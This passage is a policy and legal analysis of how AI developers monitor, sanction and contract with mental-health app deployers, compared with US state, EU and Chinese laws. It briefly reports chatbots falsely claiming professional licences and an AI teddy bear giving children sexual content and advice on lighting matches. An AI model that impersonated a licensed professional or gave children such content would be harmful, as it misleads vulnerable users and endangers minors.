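| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not stored after processing | Safety signals, but no text |
| The same, with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI stores flagged content | Flagged content |
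| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not stored unless flagged or legally required | Classifier results and possibly flagged content |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud, if it chooses this | No human review by Anthropic required |

The last row describes a system that Anthropic began to introduce in autumn 2026. It grew out of a dispute over Anthropic's most capable models. *Covered Models*, by Anthropic, requires data from these models to be kept for at least 30 days by default on every platform. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this requirement with OpenAI's plan. The difference has since narrowed, because the new system lets businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

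Until that system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models for internal business applications. A hospital's tool for summarising notes might qualify, but Maya apparently wouldn't, because the public uses it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to zero-retention traffic.

Under the new system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. This makes sense for the dangers the paper names, which include cyberattacks, biological misuse and stolen credentials. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen its password. The system would be much less suitable for detecting a health company that knowingly skips clinical review, because the company would receive the evidence against itself. Anthropic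 doesn't list missing reviews among the system's targets.

Developers have good reasons to accept less monitoring in mental health. Subscribers tell Maya about assaults, addictions and affairs, and many would be upset to learn that an employee of a company they had never dealt with could read what they wrote. Keeping every transcript also wouldn't show whether the reviewer was licensed. To check duties like that one, a developer would learn more from the deployer's staffing and review records than from more transcripts.

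### Models reached through a cloud provider

Even on the same cloud, the company that holds evidence of a breach can depend on which Claude product the deployer uses. If the company behind Maya uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for accessing models, AWS processes the data, and Anthropic refers customers there for AWS's data retention rules. The same is true of Google for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud. But Anthropic processes the data for Claude Platform on AWS, the version it manages itself on Google Cloud, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

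The choice of platform also affects patient data. Anthropic doesn't offer its HIPAA-ready settings on Claude Platform on AWS, and on Bedrock a clinic has to rely on AWS's compliance terms.

On Bedrock, Anthropic sets the rule on human review, but AWS processes the conversations. Anthropic says that even when it requires data retention for its most capable models, the stored data stays with AWS or Google on the platforms they operate. It mentions, in connection with child safety, that its cloud partners run their own screening. It doesn't say whether they look for breaches of its health rules, or how they would report one to Anthropic. AWS has some reason to look, since its own policy requires human oversight of medical advice.

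Customers may also be able to limit what a cloud provider stores. An answer on a Microsoft forum advises healthcare customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure to decide whether to allow storage for abuse monitoring, and to keep proof if storage is off. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's policy, but it suggests that some of these customers have no stored conversations that anyone could review.

### Models that the deployer runs itself

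Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and Google's open health models, publish the model's parameters so that deployers can run it on their own computers. The conversations then don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't check traffic, read logs or flag accounts. Safety filters run only if the deployer installs them. If the deployer rents computers from a hosting company, that company may be able to see the traffic, but it isn't necessarily responsible for enforcing the developer's licence.

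The developer's rules still apply through the licence. Google's terms for its open health models ban unlicensed practice, for example, but Google would have to learn of a breach from a patient, a journalist, a regulator or a court case. The developer can therefore see far fewer of the breaches in the table. It would miss even encouragement of self-harm, the easiest breach to see on an API, unless someone outside the deployer noticed it.

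An open-weight model may still be the better choice for a hospital that doesn't want patient conversations to leave its premises. The hospital then has to do all its own monitoring. A well-run hospital may do this better than a distant developer, but a two-person start-up may not do it at all.

### Attestation, audit and advance approval

The general usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not require health deployers to get approval before launch, submit to audits or attest that their reviewers are qualified. Signing a BAA is the closest thing to a checkpoint, but it is now mostly automated.

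OpenAI lets eligible organisations accept its standard BAA in their account settings. An administrator confirms that they have the authority to sign, have reviewed the agreement and understand what it covers. The organisation also needs an established history of using the API. None of the listed steps requires the organisation to say what its health product does, though an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions told companies to email "details about your company and use case". Anthropic has a similar self-service process for its API.

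In the 2024 edition of the healthcare addendum, customers promised to test for accuracy and use licensed staff, but they gave OpenAI no right to inspect the test results or the licences. The addendum's only clause on opening records required OpenAI to show its own HIPAA records to the US health department. A consumer app like Maya might not sign the addendum at all, because HIPAA often doesn't cover such apps.

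Products for minors face more scrutiny, because Anthropic and OpenAI both provide for audits of the businesses that offer them. A revision app for 15-year-olds could therefore be audited when a depression app for adults would not be, at least under the published rules.

OpenAI requires much more from customers in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, who need its review and approval before they start. When considering exceptions to its policies, OpenAI looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. Platforms that give others direct access to its models also need approval. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but such platforms can make it harder to know who is using a model and for what.

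Anthropic offers advance verification to customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, who apply to have it adjust real-time safeguards that would otherwise block some of their work. A therapy chatbot doesn't usually need this adjustment, so its developer has no reason to apply. Anthropic may therefore know more about a company that tests computer networks than about one that offers a therapy chatbot.

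When OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, it criticised other AI companies that "relied primarily on usage policies as their primary safeguards" in national-security work. A critic could say the same about OpenAI's rule on licensed professionals, since OpenAI doesn't check in advance that a health app has one. OpenAI could answer that it also trains and tests its models on health questions, and that licensing boards and health regulators already supervise this field. It also presumably has far fewer national-security customers to review than businesses whose products involve health.

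Developers could ask each deployer for a screenshot of its AI notice, the name and licence number of its responsible reviewer, and a description of when review takes place. This would be less burdensome than reviewing every health app before launch, which would bring back the delays of the system OpenAI abandoned in 2022. OpenAI already checks clinicians' licences before they can use ChatGPT for Clinicians, so checking the reviewer's licence, at least, is practical. A dishonest company could lie, but a false licence number would be much easier to prove than a failure to review "meaningfully".

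Random audits could test whether the answers were true. A hypothetical developer with 2,000 health deployers might audit 5% of them each year. If each of the 100 audits took two working days, the total would be 200 days, or roughly one employee's full-time work. But any one deployer would have only about a 14% chance of being audited within three years, so a company that skipped clinical review would probably go undetected for a long time unless the developer also followed up complaints.

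## What happens to a deployer that breaks the rules?

A deployer that breaks a usage policy may receive a warning or, at worst, permanently lose access to the model. It may also have to pay the developer's costs if someone harmed by its product sues. The contracts set out these consequences in some detail. The clearest public case of a developer applying them involves a teddy bear, and there are few others.

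### From a warning to termination

Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Throttling normally means reducing how fast an app can send requests, so Maya might answer late or not at all on a busy evening. A limit could remove one model or feature. Suspension cuts the app off until the deployer fixes the problem, and termination ends the contract. Anthropic doesn't specify which breaches lead to which sanctions or promise to start with a warning. OpenAI is vaguer and tells users only that they may lose access or "experience other penalties".

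Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the policy. Anthropic doesn't have to show a pattern of violations or prove that the customer knew. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has dealt with the problem, but it accepts no liability for what the customer loses in the meantime.

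In its older *Business Terms*, OpenAI said it would suspend customers over policy only for "repeated or material violations" and would try to let them resolve the issue first. The OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025 allows suspension for any violation, without advance notice where reasonably necessary. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the edition in force since January 2026, also lists a policy violation as a ground for suspension. In principle, OpenAI could suspend a business over one unreviewed message about a dose. It probably uses this power more sparingly than the wording allows, because a developer that suspended every business over one such message would soon have few health customers.

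Both developers may terminate the contract if a customer doesn't cure a material breach within 30 days. Unreviewed medical advice is harder to cure than a missing AI label, because the company can hire a clinician to review future advice but can't take back what Maya has already told people. Neither contract specifies whether fixing the process counts as a cure.

Anthropic can also end the contract for convenience, without alleging a breach, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives OpenAI no general right to do this. But if OpenAI terminates, any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately. A clinic chain that had committed to spend $200,000 over the year and had paid $50,000 would still owe the other $150,000 after losing access.

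A deployer can also breach its contract by ignoring the developer's questions. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance, including how they use the service. If Anthropic asks who reviews Maya's advice about medication and nobody replies, the deployer is in breach even if a clinician approved every message.

A company that Anthropic has banned isn't allowed to return through a new account, and other customers aren't allowed to give it access. None of these terms stops a banned company from moving the same product to another developer's model.

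The harshest sanctions against a mental-health app also affect its subscribers. Someone who talks to Maya every night might open the app and find an error message. Neither developer's general terms require deployers to prepare for this, although a responsible company would at least have a page ready with a helpline and a way to reach a person. The risk to subscribers gives a developer a reason to try a private warning first, unless the app is putting people in danger.

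### Routes of appeal

OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake in enforcing its policies, and promises to "work to make things right". In the policy, it doesn't set a deadline for answering appeals or say whether the app stays offline while it decides. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't describe an appeal, so a suspended deployer that can't resolve the matter with Anthropic's staff would have to use the dispute clause in its contract.

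Under that clause, the parties must first try to settle the matter informally, and either can start arbitration only after 45 days, in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the wait is 60 days. A subscription app that can't answer its users for six weeks may lose most of them before an arbitrator hears the case.

Anthropic's terms also let either side seek equitable relief, such as a court order to restore access. A deployer that won such an order might not keep its access for long, because Anthropic could still end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

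People who build custom GPTs have less protection. OpenAI may remove any GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice, so someone who publishes a "stress companion" this way could lose it without having broken a rule.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. It doesn't stop a patient from suing the developer, since she never signed the contract, but it can determine who pays in the end.

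OpenAI and Anthropic both agree to cover customers against certain claims that the developer's services infringe someone's intellectual property. Neither makes a similar promise about claims that a model's reply injured someone. If Maya's advice puts a subscriber in hospital and the subscriber sues the company behind the app, the company can't use these clauses to make the developer pay.

A customer's promises to Anthropic are much wider than Anthropic's promises to the customer. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to use that breaks the usage policy or to inputs that the customer or its users provide, and must pay any resulting judgment. Since every conversation starts with an input, Anthropic could try to use the second ground even where the deployer had followed the policy, though a court or arbitrator might reject such a broad reading.

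OpenAI's May 2025 agreement more plainly requires the customer to cover claims related to its application, whether or not the customer has broken a rule. A company that employed Dr Osei to check every message about medication would still have to cover the claim if a patient sued OpenAI over the app.

Suppose the company behind Maya pays its developer $60,000 a year. Maya tells a subscriber to halve her dose, no clinician reviews the message, and she becomes seriously ill. She sues, and a court orders the developer to pay her $2 million. Under either contract, the company would probably owe the developer the full $2 million. Both contracts normally cap each side's liability at the last 12 months' payments, here $60,000, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

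Suppose the developer suspends Maya by mistake and the company loses $500,000 in subscriptions. Anthropic's terms exclude all liability for suspensions. OpenAI's agreement excludes lost profits in most cases and caps most other losses at $60,000. Despite their even-handed wording, the caps limit what a deployer can recover for the losses it is most likely to suffer, but not what it may have to pay for the losses it is most likely to cause.

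| | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for suspension | Any breach of the agreement or policies | Reasonable belief that the customer or a user is breaking the policy |
| Termination for breach | Material breach, after 30 days to cure it | Material breach, after 30 days to cure it |
| Termination without a breach | No general right | On 30 days' notice |
| Informal talks before arbitration | 60 days | 45 days |
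| Claims the deployer must cover | Related to its app, its content or a breach of the agreement | Related to inputs or a breach of the usage policy |
| Usual cap on liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
| Cap applies to the indemnity | No | No |

A deployer doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. If a patient proved that Anthropic had broken a consumer-protection statute, the deployer could refuse to pay for that part of the claim. Ordinary negligence isn't on the list, so the parties might argue about whether it counts as a violation of the law. The customer's indemnity in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no matching exception.

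The deployer's duties would also weaken its position in such a dispute. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, it must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate, and warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. This requirement to warn users is separate from the AI notices in the usage policy, so a company that had read only that policy could easily miss it.

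An indemnity is worth no more than the deployer can pay. A two-person start-up that owed $2 million would probably go bankrupt, and the developer would have to pay most of the judgment itself. Insurance could help both the start-up and the developer, but neither developer's general terms require health deployers to carry it.

US federal customers have different terms under the OpenAI agreement that Carahsoft passes on to them. The version approved on 30 April 2026 drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI can suspend the service because of legal requirements or security emergencies, but not because a customer breached its policies. It must also keep providing the service until any dispute ends. The cap on OpenAI's liability doesn't apply to injury or death caused by its negligence.

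A federal hospital and a small therapy company could therefore use the same model for the same task and face very different risks. The difference probably comes from government purchasing rules and has little to do with patient safety. Still, it shows that OpenAI can do business without these clauses when a customer can't or won't accept them.

A deployer that uses Google's models may not have either of these arrangements. It would need to check the terms on suspension, indemnity and liability in its contract for Google Cloud or the Gemini API.

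### Kumma the teddy bear

In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, published tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that the bear explained how to light matches and talked about sexual fetishes. AFP reported that the researchers found more graphic sexual material in conversations that lasted up to an hour. A five-minute check might have missed this material, so companion apps should be tested in long conversations too.

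OpenAI acted quickly once the findings were public. By 14 November it had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). It cited its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that these rules apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". But it didn't claim in the statement that its own monitoring had caught the bear before PIRG did, even though the breaches were in the conversations themselves.

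FoloToy took Kumma and its other AI toys off sale and told PIRG it had begun a safety audit of all its products. It later resumed sales and said it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*.

Reports differ on which model the bear used next. AFP found that FoloToy's website described a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI was "seemingly" letting FoloToy use its models again. Both could be right if FoloToy switched to Coze during the suspension and then returned to OpenAI.

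If FoloToy did switch to Coze, the suspension punished the company but didn't keep an AI bear away from children. If OpenAI restored access, other deployers would benefit from knowing what FoloToy had to show first, such as test results or an age-appropriate model. CNN also quoted R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, as calling the removal of one product a good step but "far from a systemic fix".

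### Project December and Koko

An earlier case, closer to mental health, involved Project December, a website where people could design their own chatbots on GPT-3. Some used it to simulate someone who had died. The site, created by the game designer Jason Rohrer, drew wide attention in 2021 after a newspaper reported that a man had talked to a simulation of his late fiancée. By Rohrer's account, OpenAI then asked him to add content filters and monitor users' conversations. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access that year.

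The dispute was about safeguards that Rohrer wouldn't add, and OpenAI didn't need to show that the site had hurt anyone. In 2021 OpenAI still reviewed applications in advance, so it had more reason to look closely at an individual product than it does now. Rohrer objected to the monitoring as an intrusion on private conversations. A grieving user might have agreed, although the monitoring could also have helped to find someone in danger.

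Koko's experiment with GPT-3 in peer support ended differently. When Rob Morris described it in January 2023, he said Koko had already withdrawn the feature. The well-known accounts mention no penalty from OpenAI. Koko later helped Anthropic develop its crisis guidance, so developers evidently didn't shun it over the episode.

FoloToy lost access over sexual content for children, and Project December over missing safeguards. Neither was a healthcare business, so their cases are weak evidence of how a developer would treat a therapy company that had quietly stopped having clinicians review messages.

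### Is enforcement rare, or is it private?

A thin public record could mean that developers seldom punish deployers. It could also mean that they do so regularly and tell nobody else.

The contracts make it plausible that developers enforce their rules privately. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Disputes go to arbitration, which is normally private, so they leave no court file. The deployer also has a reason to keep quiet, since few people would confide in an app after reading that its supplier had suspended it for unsafe advice. OpenAI did confirm that it had suspended FoloToy, but PIRG had already made the problem public.

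Even if AI developers enforce their rules privately, outsiders should see signs of it. Apps would sometimes go offline without explanation or change models in a hurry. An AI label might appear on several products within weeks of each other. Some founders who felt unfairly treated would complain online. Most importantly, outsiders who tested a sample of health apps would find few obvious breaches, because AI developers would already have dealt with them.

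If enforcement is rare, the same testers would find many obvious breaches and would still find them six months later. Nearly all public cases would begin with an outsider, such as a consumer group or a reporter. FoloToy's case did, but that also fits the other explanation, because cases started by outsiders are the most likely to become public, however many other cases there are.

The two explanations may each be right about different rules. If an app encourages self-harm, the AI developer has strong reasons to warn the business before anyone else notices. Developers can rarely detect that a business has skipped clinical review, so it would be surprising if they punished many businesses for it. On this view, a therapy company is much more likely to hear from the AI developer about what its chatbot says than about a lack of clinical review.

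Marks & Clerk questions how Anthropic's safety teams will in practice ban users who break its new policy, and whether more cases will follow against businesses that fail to enforce the terms against their own users. The firm also asks whether contractual remedies are enough without government enforcement.

Developers could answer much of this question by reporting how many business customers they warned, suspended and terminated, and which rule each had broken. A useful report would also count health cases separately and include the number of successful appeals. Developers could publish these figures without naming customers, so confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving them out. A total of banned accounts wouldn't be enough, because one spammer can open hundreds of accounts and a hospital chain may have only one.

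### Protecting patients or shifting liability

Some lawyers see clauses like OpenAI's rule on licensed advice mainly as protection for the developer. In Bloomberg Government's article on the October 2025 wording, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract to give advice, and a developer can more easily deny that one exists if its terms tell people to involve a professional. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could countersue them for breaking its terms, but he doubted whether the wording would be enough to protect it.

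They were mostly discussing legal advice from ChatGPT. Under the 2026 wording, this kind of countersuit would work better against the company behind Maya than against one of its subscribers.

However, Anthropic says its high-risk requirements are "meant to protect individuals", and OpenAI presents its policies as part of a wider set of safety measures. OpenAI didn't answer Bloomberg Government's question about its intent.

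OpenAI's motives for its rule on licensed advice are hard to prove, but the contracts provide some evidence. OpenAI's indemnity already covers claims about a deployer's app even if the deployer has broken no rule, so the rule adds little to what OpenAI can recover from a business. It might still help OpenAI in court by letting the company say that it had required a professional's involvement.

The liability reading is stronger for Anthropic because one ground of its indemnity depends on a breach of the usage policy, so each new duty in that policy adds to the situations in which the deployer must pay. For example, a vendor that can no longer rely on the old business-to-business limit now risks both losing access and having to pay under the indemnity.

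Yet several of Anthropic's rules would be odd choices for a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits. The advice notice tells patients that AI helped make a decision about them, which gives an unhappy patient another possible party to sue. Anthropic reduces this risk by not requiring the notice to name its model. The exemption for wholly favourable decisions is consistent with both avoiding lawsuits and protecting patients, since someone whose treatment an insurer has approved is unlikely to sue or be harmed.

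A rule can protect both patients and the developer. If the threat of a $2 million indemnity persuades the company behind Maya to hire Dr Osei, subscribers are safer, whatever Anthropic's lawyers intended. The threat works best on a business with assets to lose and a lawyer who has read the contract. A start-up with neither may not know that it has agreed to pay, and would have little money to pay with. Suspension would hurt the start-up more, but the developer would first have to find out that it was breaking the rules.

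## How do the policies compare with the law?

A developer can cut off a therapy app's access to its model, but a state can fine the company behind the app or ask a court to stop it. Several laws go further than the developers' rules. Illinois and Nevada restrict therapy by AI even when a clinician checks the output, and California and New York require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. Anthropic's policy on human review is often stricter than the law.

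### Who may provide therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. "Improve" could cover supportive chat for low mood, while Anthropic's definition leaves unclear whether such chat counts. The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. It also exempts peer support, but only when provided by people with lived experience, which a chatbot doesn't have.

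In Illinois, it may not be enough for a clinician to review each message, as Anthropic requires. A licensed professional there can approve a treatment plan that AI drafted, but cannot let AI interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication". In a clinical or professional setting, that includes offering empathy to someone in distress. A psychologist who edits Maya's drafts and sends them herself could argue that the client is talking to her. The argument is much weaker if the replies come from Maya and the psychologist only approves them.

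The Act's definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians. On a literal reading, Dr Osei, a psychiatrist, couldn't supply the licence the company needs, though Illinois presumably didn't mean to stop psychiatrists from practising.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The ban covers an app designed to treat depression, but probably not a general chatbot that sometimes discusses it. Nevada's therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and organising session notes. Public schools may not use AI to perform a counsellor's mental-health duties, so a school wellbeing app that OpenAI and Anthropic would allow could be unlawful in Nevada.

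More states followed in 2026. Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 13 April. According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont now require therapy to come from a qualified professional. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado and Tennessee, but according to the National Law Review, those two states forbid companies to represent AI as a therapist without banning the chatbots themselves. A deployer that relied on Ruder's list might withdraw from both states unnecessarily.

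States also differ on what therapists may do with AI. Colorado and Maine let AI suggest treatment if the clinician reviews and approves the output, which is close to Anthropic's rule. Rhode Island generally forbids therapists from using AI to determine treatment plans.

California's governor vetoed a similar bill, SB 903, on 30 September 2026. It would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage. He objected partly because the bill would have required direct approval of even routine screening decisions. Anthropic's contract terms include a requirement close to the one he considered too broad for a law.

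California's governor signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care, and may not let AI perform licensed clinical functions on its own, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Lawmakers removed a clause from an earlier version that barred clinical decisions based solely on AI output, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) notes. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires a review of every high-risk recommendation.

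### One app in Illinois and Utah

Suppose the company behind Maya uses Claude to guide people with depression through therapy exercises. A psychologist approves every reply that Anthropic counts as high-risk, and the app has a clear AI label. The company sells the app in Chicago and Salt Lake City.

Utah permits such apps. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) regulates chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help treat a mental health condition, but it doesn't require a clinician to review their replies. If the company dismissed the psychologist, it could still comply with Utah's chatbot law but would breach Anthropic's policy. The app is probably unlawful in Illinois even if the company keeps the psychologist.

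| Version of Maya | Anthropic's health rules | Illinois | Utah's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats depression, with no clinician | Breach | Breach | Allowed, with disclosure and data limits |
| Treats depression, and a psychologist approves high-risk replies | Complies | Probably a breach | Allowed, on the same terms |
| Gives general lessons on sleep and stress, and doesn't claim to offer therapy | Outside, as wellness content | Probably exempt, as self-help | Probably outside |

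Anthropic's terms forbid illegal use, so the Illinois version breaches the contract as well as breaking state law. In Utah, breaching Anthropic's terms is not in itself illegal, because state law does not require companies to follow them.

The size of the Illinois penalty is hard to predict because the state may charge up to $10,000 "per violation" and the Act doesn't define a violation. If offering the app counts as one violation, the company could owe at most $10,000. If each of 200 Illinois subscribers counts as a separate violation, it could owe up to $2 million.

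The company also needs to know where its subscribers are when they use the chatbot. Utah's law protects anyone who uses it while in the state, including a visitor from Chicago. If the company blocked only people with Illinois billing addresses, a Utah subscriber could still use the chatbot on a trip to Chicago.

### Telling people about the AI

Utah law requires Maya to disclose that it is an AI before a subscriber first uses it, when she starts a chat after more than seven days away, and whenever she asks. The law is stricter than OpenAI's policy for text chat, which has no general disclosure rule. It is also slightly stricter than Anthropic's policy, because a permanent label wouldn't by itself meet the requirement to disclose when she asks.

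Under Utah's data rules, a deployer can share identifiable health information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, which would normally include the model's developer. But both companies must then follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if the deployer were a healthcare provider and the developer its business associate. A deployer whose app HIPAA doesn't otherwise cover might therefore need something like a business associate agreement in Utah. The deployer also can't use what subscribers say to choose which products to advertise to them.

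California's medical-privacy law can also cover apps that fall outside HIPAA. It already treats businesses that offer certain digital mental-health services as healthcare providers, and AB 1979 extends this to businesses that offer healthcare chatbots.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to put a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health and to include instructions for reaching a human. In a continuous chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. Neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

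Anthropic doesn't make that exception, so AI-written advice that Dr Osei has reviewed and signed could comply with California's rule and still breach Anthropic's policy.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people are informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty falls on the "provider", which would probably include the company behind Maya if it develops the app and sells it under its own name. Anthropic requires a similar notice for chatbots, but makes no exception for obvious cases and also requires the notice at the start of later sessions unless there is a permanent label.

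The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with €500,000 in turnover would therefore face a fine of at most €15,000.

### Claims to be a therapist

OpenAI's ban on implying that an AI holds credentials resembles a California law in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), known as AB 489, extends existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids implying that the AI's advice comes from a licensed human.

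OpenAI and Anthropic leave open who is responsible when a chatbot invents a licence without being told to. AB 489 helps answer this because it applies to a system's "advertising or functionality". A company whose chatbot did this in California would find it hard to argue that the law covers only advertisements. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so repeated claims could be costly.

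Nevada law is stricter about titles than Anthropic's policy. A company there may not call its AI a therapist, counsellor or doctor, or imply that it can provide professional mental health care. "Meet Maya, your AI therapist" probably complies with Anthropic's policy but would be unlawful in Nevada. The law has no exception for true claims of this kind, so a company might take a risk by advertising in Nevada that Maya treats depression, even if it had run a good trial.

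Nebraska also passed a law in April 2026 that requires conversational AI services to disclose that they are AI and prohibits claims that they are designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Individuals can sue under Tennessee's ban on presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026), though a wiki is a weak source on what a law allows.

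These laws haven't stopped chatbots from claiming to be licensed. In April 2026, a California Senate committee considering SB 903 noted continuing concerns about such claims (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026)).

### Responding to a crisis

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't require a crisis protocol in their general usage policies, but California and New York require one for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law's other main feature is regular reminders to minors that they are talking to a chatbot,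 according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It also requires that all users, including adults, be reminded at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the companion isn't human. Maya, which remembers subscribers and asks how they feel, would probably count as a companion in both states.

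An app that simply ended the chat when a subscriber mentioned suicide might not violate any developer's ban, but it would probably break both states' laws.

In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, which requires companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots and, in certain cases, to tell parents when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids from Technology* (2026) reports that the law also sets time limits for young users and requires timely crisis support. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires deployers to notify parents.

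China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than the laws in California or New York. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, the company had to have a person take over the conversation and had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Chinese regulators often revise drafts, so the final rules may differ and a deployer would need to check them.

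A clinic with patients in several states might face conflicting duties. New York's law requires a companion chatbot to detect suicidal thoughts, while Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The clinic could argue that an AI that flags a suicidal statement is detecting what a patient said, not an emotion. Illinois would do better to add an explicit exception for emergencies.

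The table compares the main laws with the developers' rules as they stand in December 2026. The comparisons are interpretations.

| Law | Compared with the developers' rules | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Stricter | State professional regulator | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | Stricter | State health division; licensing boards for clinicians | Up to $15,000 per violation; discipline for clinicians |
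| Utah chatbot law | Stricter on disclosure and data; looser than Anthropic on review | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California AB 3030, patient messages | Stricter than OpenAI; looser than Anthropic for reviewed messages | Health-facility regulators and medical boards | Licensing sanctions |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Stricter than OpenAI for text; roughly equal to Anthropic | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
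| California AB 489, credentials | Roughly equal to OpenAI, but clearer about the chatbot's own claims | Professional licensing boards | Injunctions and existing penalties for false titles |
| California SB 243, companions | Stricter | Injured users, through the courts | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York companion law | Stricter | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
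| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | Looser than Anthropic on review | Professional boards and health-facility regulators | Professional discipline and licensing sanctions |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Stricter on crises, judging by the draft | Internet regulators | The draft allowed them to suspend a service |

### Medical device or wellness product

In the United States, an app that can be sold without a therapist's licence may still need authorisation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at intended use, which it judges from a company's claims and the product's design. Software intended to diagnose or treat a condition is generally a device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not.

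The FDA's guidance on general wellness, reissued in January 2026, covers low-risk products for things like relaxation, sleep and stress, so "Maya helps you relax" is a wellness claim. The guidance also lets a company say that healthy habits may help people live well with certain chronic conditions, including anxiety. But it doesn't cover claims to treat an anxiety disorder, so saying "Maya treats panic disorder" makes the app look like a medical device.

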